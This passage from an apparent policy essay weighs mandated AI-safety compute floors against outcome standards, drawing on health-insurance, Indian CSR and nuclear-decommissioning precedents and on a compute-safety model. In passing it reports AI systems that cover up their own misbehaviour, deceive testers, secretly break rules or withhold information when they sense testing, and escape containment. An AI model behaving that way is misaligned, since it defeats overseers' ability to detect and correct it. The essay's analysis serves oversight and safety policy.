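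The inspector would need to talk to staff as well as read files. Chiodo said that an auditor given a million documents can't get anything done, just like an auditor given none. An engineer can explain in ten minutes which of Larkfield's 500 tests people worry about. METR warned in October that AI systems could start to cover up evidence of their own misbehavior, so Larkfield's agents should have no way to change the logs that inspectors will read.

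At present, nobody can certify that a model lacks a dangerous ability or that it will behave as well with a million customers as it did with a dozen testers, and nobody can calculate a reliable yearly chance of catastrophe for a laboratory. An inspector can judge whether Larkfield looked hard for these dangers and dealt properly with the ones it found. But an inspector today might well pass two laboratories with equally good security, records and staff, even if one of them had trained a model that would deceive its users a month later.

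## Whether required spending produces safety

Inspectors can't yet detect a hidden tendency to deceive in an AI model. Supporters of a spending floor hope it will pay for research that eventually lets inspectors do so. They assume that extra money or compute would make AI less dangerous. No government has imposed a spending floor on AI companies, but governments have required spending in other industries, and economists have studied how the companies responded.

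### Health insurers that let costs rise

Since 2011, US health insurers have had to spend a minimum share of their premiums on medical care. The minimum is 80 percent on policies for individuals and small employers, and 85 percent on policies for large employers. An insurer that falls short must refund the difference to its customers. Congress intended the rule to lower premiums.

Suppose an insurer must spend at least 80 percent of its premiums on care, but collects $100 and spends only $70. It could refund $10, which would leave $20 for running costs and profit. It could cut the premium to $87.50, so that $70 is 80 percent of it, and keep $17.50. Or it could keep charging $100 and let the cost of care rise to $80, which would also leave $20 and save it from having to bargain with hospitals over prices.

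*Regulating Markups in U.S. Health Insurance* (Cicala, Lieber and Marone, 2018) uses insurers' accounts from 2005 to 2013 to study a rule requiring insurers to spend a minimum share of premiums on care. It compares insurers that had been spending less than the minimum with those that already complied or were exempt. For individual policies, the insurers below the minimum had been spending about 71 percent of premiums on care. The rule raised that share by about 7 percentage points relative to the others, almost entirely because these insurers spent more on care. Their medical costs rose by about 7 percent on average over three years (95 percent confidence interval roughly 1 to 13 percent), and by 11 percent in the third year. Premiums may have fallen at first, but the researchers found no lasting reduction. For group policies, they estimated a 2 percent rise in medical costs, which could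 easily be due to chance.

Relabeling office expenses as care can't explain the result, because insurers' office expenses fell far too little. A more serious doubt is that other parts of the same health law also took effect around 2011 and may have contributed to the rise in the share. However, the rise was similar in comparisons of insurers within the same state and year.

Cicala and colleagues don't conclude that patients were worse off. The extra money may have bought more generous coverage, or hospitals may have charged more for the same care. The federal agency in charge cited the refunds and the higher shares as proof of success, but neither shows whether anyone got better care.

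This is partly encouraging for a safety floor, because the rule did increase spending on what the law favored. But the rule also removed a reason to be economical. Suppose a floor requires Larkfield to use 5,100 chips for safety, and its engineers find a way to run their deception tests on 500 chips instead of 2,000. Larkfield could have used the other 1,500 chips to make money, but the floor means it must find more safety work for them or keep running the tests on 2,000. Both options count equally toward the floor, although new safety research would be much more valuable.

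### India's 2 percent rule

Under India's Companies Act of 2013, larger companies had to spend at least 2 percent of their average profit on social causes such as education, health and the environment, or explain why they spent less. The rule applied from the financial year that ended in March 2015.

*The Impact of Mandated Corporate Social Responsibility* (Dharmapala and Khanna, 2016) compared spending in the years just before and after the rule began, using the 55 of India's 100 largest companies that were profitable and had complete figures. The 45 that had been spending less than 2 percent of profit raised their average from about 0.8 to 1.5 percent. The 10 that had been spending 2 percent or more cut theirs from about 2.7 to 2.2 percent. Total spending rose by 16 percent, to 35.6 billion rupees, but the cuts offset two-fifths of the increase from the other companies.

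Ten companies is a very small sample, and the rule covered all the large companies, so there were no exempt large companies to compare them with. Companies that spend an unusually large amount one year also tend to spend less the next year anyway. That probably isn't the whole explanation, because companies that had been spending between 1 and 2 percent also raised their spending, even though they were already spending more than was typical. In the rule's first year, many companies ended up close to exactly 2 percent.

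Dharmapala and Khanna suggest that generous companies may have been paying for a good reputation. A company that gave 4 percent stood out when others gave nothing. Once the others gave 2 percent, it would have had to give much more to stand out as clearly, and may have decided this wasn't worth the money. The law may also have made 2 percent seem like the proper amount.

A low safety floor could have the same effect. Suppose Larkfield uses 4 percent of its research compute for safety and Brightwater, an equally large rival, uses 12 percent. If both move to a floor of 8 percent, their total safety compute doesn't change, but the public is worse off if Brightwater had the better safety team. A floor above what any company does now would avoid this. Forbidding companies to reduce their share would be riskier, because a company that couldn't undo an increase would hesitate to make one.

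Only about a third of the large Indian companies with usable data spent the full 2 percent in the first year. Many of the others said the rule was new and they hadn't had time to find worthy projects. Larkfield could truthfully say the same if a law quadrupled its safety budget in one quarter. Since 2021, India has required companies to put unspent money into special accounts or public funds, which is similar to letting a laboratory pay its shortfall into a research fund.

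Companies covered by the rule also became less likely to advertise, which suggests that some of them substituted social spending for marketing. A laboratory might likewise choose safety projects that bring good publicity. The study measured what companies spent but not whether the money improved schools or hospitals.

### Saving up to dismantle a reactor

American nuclear operators must set money aside to dismantle their reactors. This rule has an advantage over the other two because the money is for a job with a defined end. Before a site can be released for any use, the operator must clean it until the remaining radioactivity would expose a person there to no more than 25 millirem a year, less than a tenth of the natural background dose.

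The Nuclear Regulatory Commission sets the minimum amount with a formula. For a large pressurized water reactor, the most common design, the formula starts at $105 million in 1986 prices and adjusts for later changes in wages and in the cost of energy and waste disposal. Operators usually build up the money in a trust fund outside their control and report the balance at least every two years.

Even for this job, the formula can set the minimum far too low. In 2012 the Government Accountability Office compared it with detailed estimates for 12 reactors, and for five of them the formula gave only 57 to 76 percent of the detailed figure. If a reactor would cost $800 million to dismantle, its operator could meet a minimum of $480 million and still be $320 million short. But engineers who have dismantled reactors can find such a gap years in advance, and the operator can add to the fund.

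Security engineers could estimate what it would cost Larkfield to isolate its test computers, protect its model weights and monitor its agents. A law could make the company reserve that amount, which would be easier to justify than making it reserve a percentage of its compute. No one can make a similar estimate for research into deceptive models, because nobody knows which experiments would solve the problem or how many it would take.

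### What more compute buys in Gan's model

Gan assumes a general relationship between compute and safety instead of estimating the cost of each project. The model starts with a company that uses 50 percent of its compute for capabilities research, 5 percent for safety and 45 percent for customers. Its total compute doubles every six months. Over 18 months, its AI goes from fully automating programming to outperforming top experts at almost everything. Without extra safety work, there is a 75 percent chance that people permanently lose control of AI during that time.

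Safety research adds to a stock of knowledge, S, and the danger at any moment is multiplied by e^(−S). Each month, S grows by

0.086 × (½ + ½ × √(s ÷ 5))

where s is the percentage of compute that goes to safety. At 5 percent, the part in brackets equals 1, and knowledge alone would halve the danger about every eight months. At 20 percent, it equals 1.5, and halving takes a little over five months. So quadrupling the compute speeds up learning by only half. The first ½ stands for learning that needs no dedicated compute, such as what a company discovers by studying models already in use.

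The table shows the results when the company takes extra safety compute from customers, keeps each share constant and leaves capabilities research at 50 percent.

| Safety | Customers | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| 5 percent | 45 percent | 75 percent |
| 15 percent | 35 percent | 58 percent |
| 31 percent | 19 percent | 41 percent |
| 46 percent | 4 percent | 31 percent |

Safety spending works best when it is concentrated early. For the same loss of service to customers as in the 15 percent row, the company could put more than a third of its compute into safety at the start and return to 5 percent by the time its AI is halfway to the final level. This would bring the chance of catastrophe down to 51 percent instead of 58 (or to 14 percent if the chance starts at 25). Knowledge gained early protects against more of the later danger, and customers lose less early on, when there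 is less compute and the models are weaker. A constant minimum would lose some of this benefit.

The company could instead take the compute from capabilities research. Halving that research would extend the 18 months to about 22, so people would be exposed to each dangerous model for longer. In the main version, taking compute from customers would sacrifice less, because they could use 95 percent of the compute once capabilities research was no longer needed.

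This conclusion reverses if capabilities research takes more than 64 percent of compute. According to Gan, Anthropic's accounts show that at least 73 percent of its compute spending in the first half of 2026 went to something other than paying customers. If all of that went to capabilities research, the extra safety compute in the model would come from that research. But the 73 percent also covers free users and other internal work, so the share for capabilities research could be below 64 percent.

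All these percentages are outputs of a calibrated model, not measurements, and Gan describes them as the consequences of one scenario. The 75 percent and the 18 months come from an example by AI Futures Project, which offered its numbers only as an illustration. Gan chose the 0.086, which determines how much safety research achieves, so that a 12-month pause at the start would cut the chance of catastrophe from 75 to 40 percent. The 40 percent comes from the same example, where it applied to a different policy, a limit on each company's risk.

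The model therefore can't be evidence that compute produces safety, because it assumes this. If the assumption is right, the model is useful for comparing ways to allocate compute. Its results also depend heavily on other assumptions. The main version treats the danger as over after the 18 months. In a version where the danger continues, a constant rule with the same limit on lost service leaves a 99 percent chance of catastrophe. If safety research taught nothing, moving compute to it from capabilities research would increase the risk, because people would spend longer with dangerous models.

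### Whether chips can replace researchers

Some safety research clearly needs a lot of compute. AI Futures Project cites large experiments and monitoring, which can improve when the monitor has more compute. More chips would probably also have helped OpenAI's Superalignment team.

A shortage of researchers may soon limit safety work more than a shortage of chips. If Larkfield has 40 safety researchers and 1,200 safety chips, each researcher has 30 chips. A floor that raised the total to 5,100 chips would give each about 128. The researchers could run bigger experiments, but they would have no more time to think of good ones or check the results. Larkfield could hire researchers from other laboratories or from the groups that inspect it, but that would leave those organizations with fewer.

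AI could remove this limit by doing the research itself. IFP reports an experiment in which Anthropic's models proposed and tested ideas on an open problem in AI safety. The models improved performance by 97 percent, compared with 23 percent for two human researchers given a similar amount of time (five to seven days). If that held for safety research in general, a company could use chips to do research directly, and a compute floor would make much more sense.

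The test covered only one problem, though, with two people for comparison, and Anthropic was testing its own models. The problem also had a score, so the models could check whether an idea had worked. Much of safety research is working out what to measure, and the poor judgment shown by the AI agents that helped investigate the Hugging Face attack is a reason to doubt that AI can do that yet. A laboratory that relied on AI for safety research would also need to know that the AI wasn't hiding its own faults. At present, spending on compute probably produces a lot of progress on problems with a clear score and much less on others.

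Successful safety research can also make AI more capable. In 2017, researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind, several of them concerned with safety, published a way to teach AI goals that are hard to write down, by having people compare examples of its behavior. In 2022, OpenAI reported that people preferred the answers of a model trained this way to those of the original GPT-3, which was more than 100 times larger. The method made models better at following instructions and helped turn them into a mass-market product. If the extra revenue pays for faster capabilities research, that offsets some of the safety benefit.

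It can be hard to tell whether a higher safety score came from safety research. In *Safetywashing* (2024), Richard Ren and colleagues compared language models' results on safety tests with a measure of their general capability. On many of the tests, including one of truthfulness, more capable models scored higher, so a company could improve its score just by training a bigger model. On others, including tests of knowledge useful for making weapons, more capable models scored worse. The models in the study are now old, but the problem remains. If Larkfield's truthfulness score rises from 60 to 75, but the bigger model would have scored 73 without any safety work, its safety team contributed only 2 points.

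Later work has measured the effect of safety training more directly. In September 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research reported that OpenAI's o3 secretly broke rules or withheld information 13 percent of the time in tests before a new kind of training, and 0.4 percent of the time after it. The model's general capability can't explain the drop, because the researchers compared the same model before and after the training. But the trained model also remarked more often that it was being tested, which may account for part of the drop.

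### Rules about spending and rules about results

A law could limit safety failures instead of setting minimum spending. A containment standard, for example, might allow no more than one in 10,000 of Larkfield's agent tests to reach an outside network without permission. Larkfield would then have a good reason to make a $10 million network change that prevented nine out of ten escapes. Under a spending floor, that change would count no more than a useless project that cost the same amount.

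The standard works because inspectors can count escapes. A limit on deception would be much less reliable, because a model that deceived its testers would pass. Research might eventually expose the deception, and a spending minimum would keep funding that research even while every test looked fine. Results are a better basis for law than spending where someone can measure them, but a minimum at least funds the search for dangers that no one can measure.

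Badly chosen standards can also reward the wrong work. If the law required a minimum truthfulness score, Larkfield might reach it by moving chips from its safety team to a bigger training run.

AI Futures Project would prefer a limit on risk to a minimum on safety spending. Under such a limit, a company would benefit from choosing a safer but more expensive design, such as one that keeps the model's reasoning readable, or from withdrawing a model caught misbehaving. But the group concedes that the limit may not encourage long-term research, because a project that produces results in three years does not reduce this month's risk. This is a good reason to keep some required spending even after the first standards exist.

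A floor could also be temporary. As regulators learned to measure a danger, they would replace the spending requirement for it with a standard. If Larkfield had to use 25 percent of its compute for safety and was using 5 percent of its compute on containment, a containment standard would lower the floor to 20 percent, and containment work would no longer count toward it. The company could then look for the cheapest way to prevent escapes and keep whatever it saved.

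However, the companies might not want standards to replace the spending minimum. If the minimum cost Larkfield $400 million a year and the standards would cost $600 million, each advance in measurement would bring Larkfield closer to a more expensive rule. If the standards would cost only $100 million, Larkfield would want them soon and might push for weak ones. Part of the required money should therefore go to outside groups that develop tests and have no financial stake in how much Larkfield pays.

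The AI Futures Project would raise its pilot spending floor only once the work seemed to be improving safety without advancing capabilities too much. To judge this, regulators would need a measure that labs couldn't meet just by training a bigger model or publishing more papers.

One promising method is to hide a fault in a model and see who can find it. In March 2025, Anthropic reported an exercise in which four teams looked for a goal it had trained into a model. The three teams with access to the model's weights and training data found it, and the fourth, which could only query the model, did not. A regulator could run similar exercises with different amounts of compute. If 4 in 10 teams found the fault with 100 chips each and 8 in 10 found it with 400, that would be some reason to raise the spending minimum. If the extra chips made no difference, the money would be better spent on improving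 access or adding researchers.
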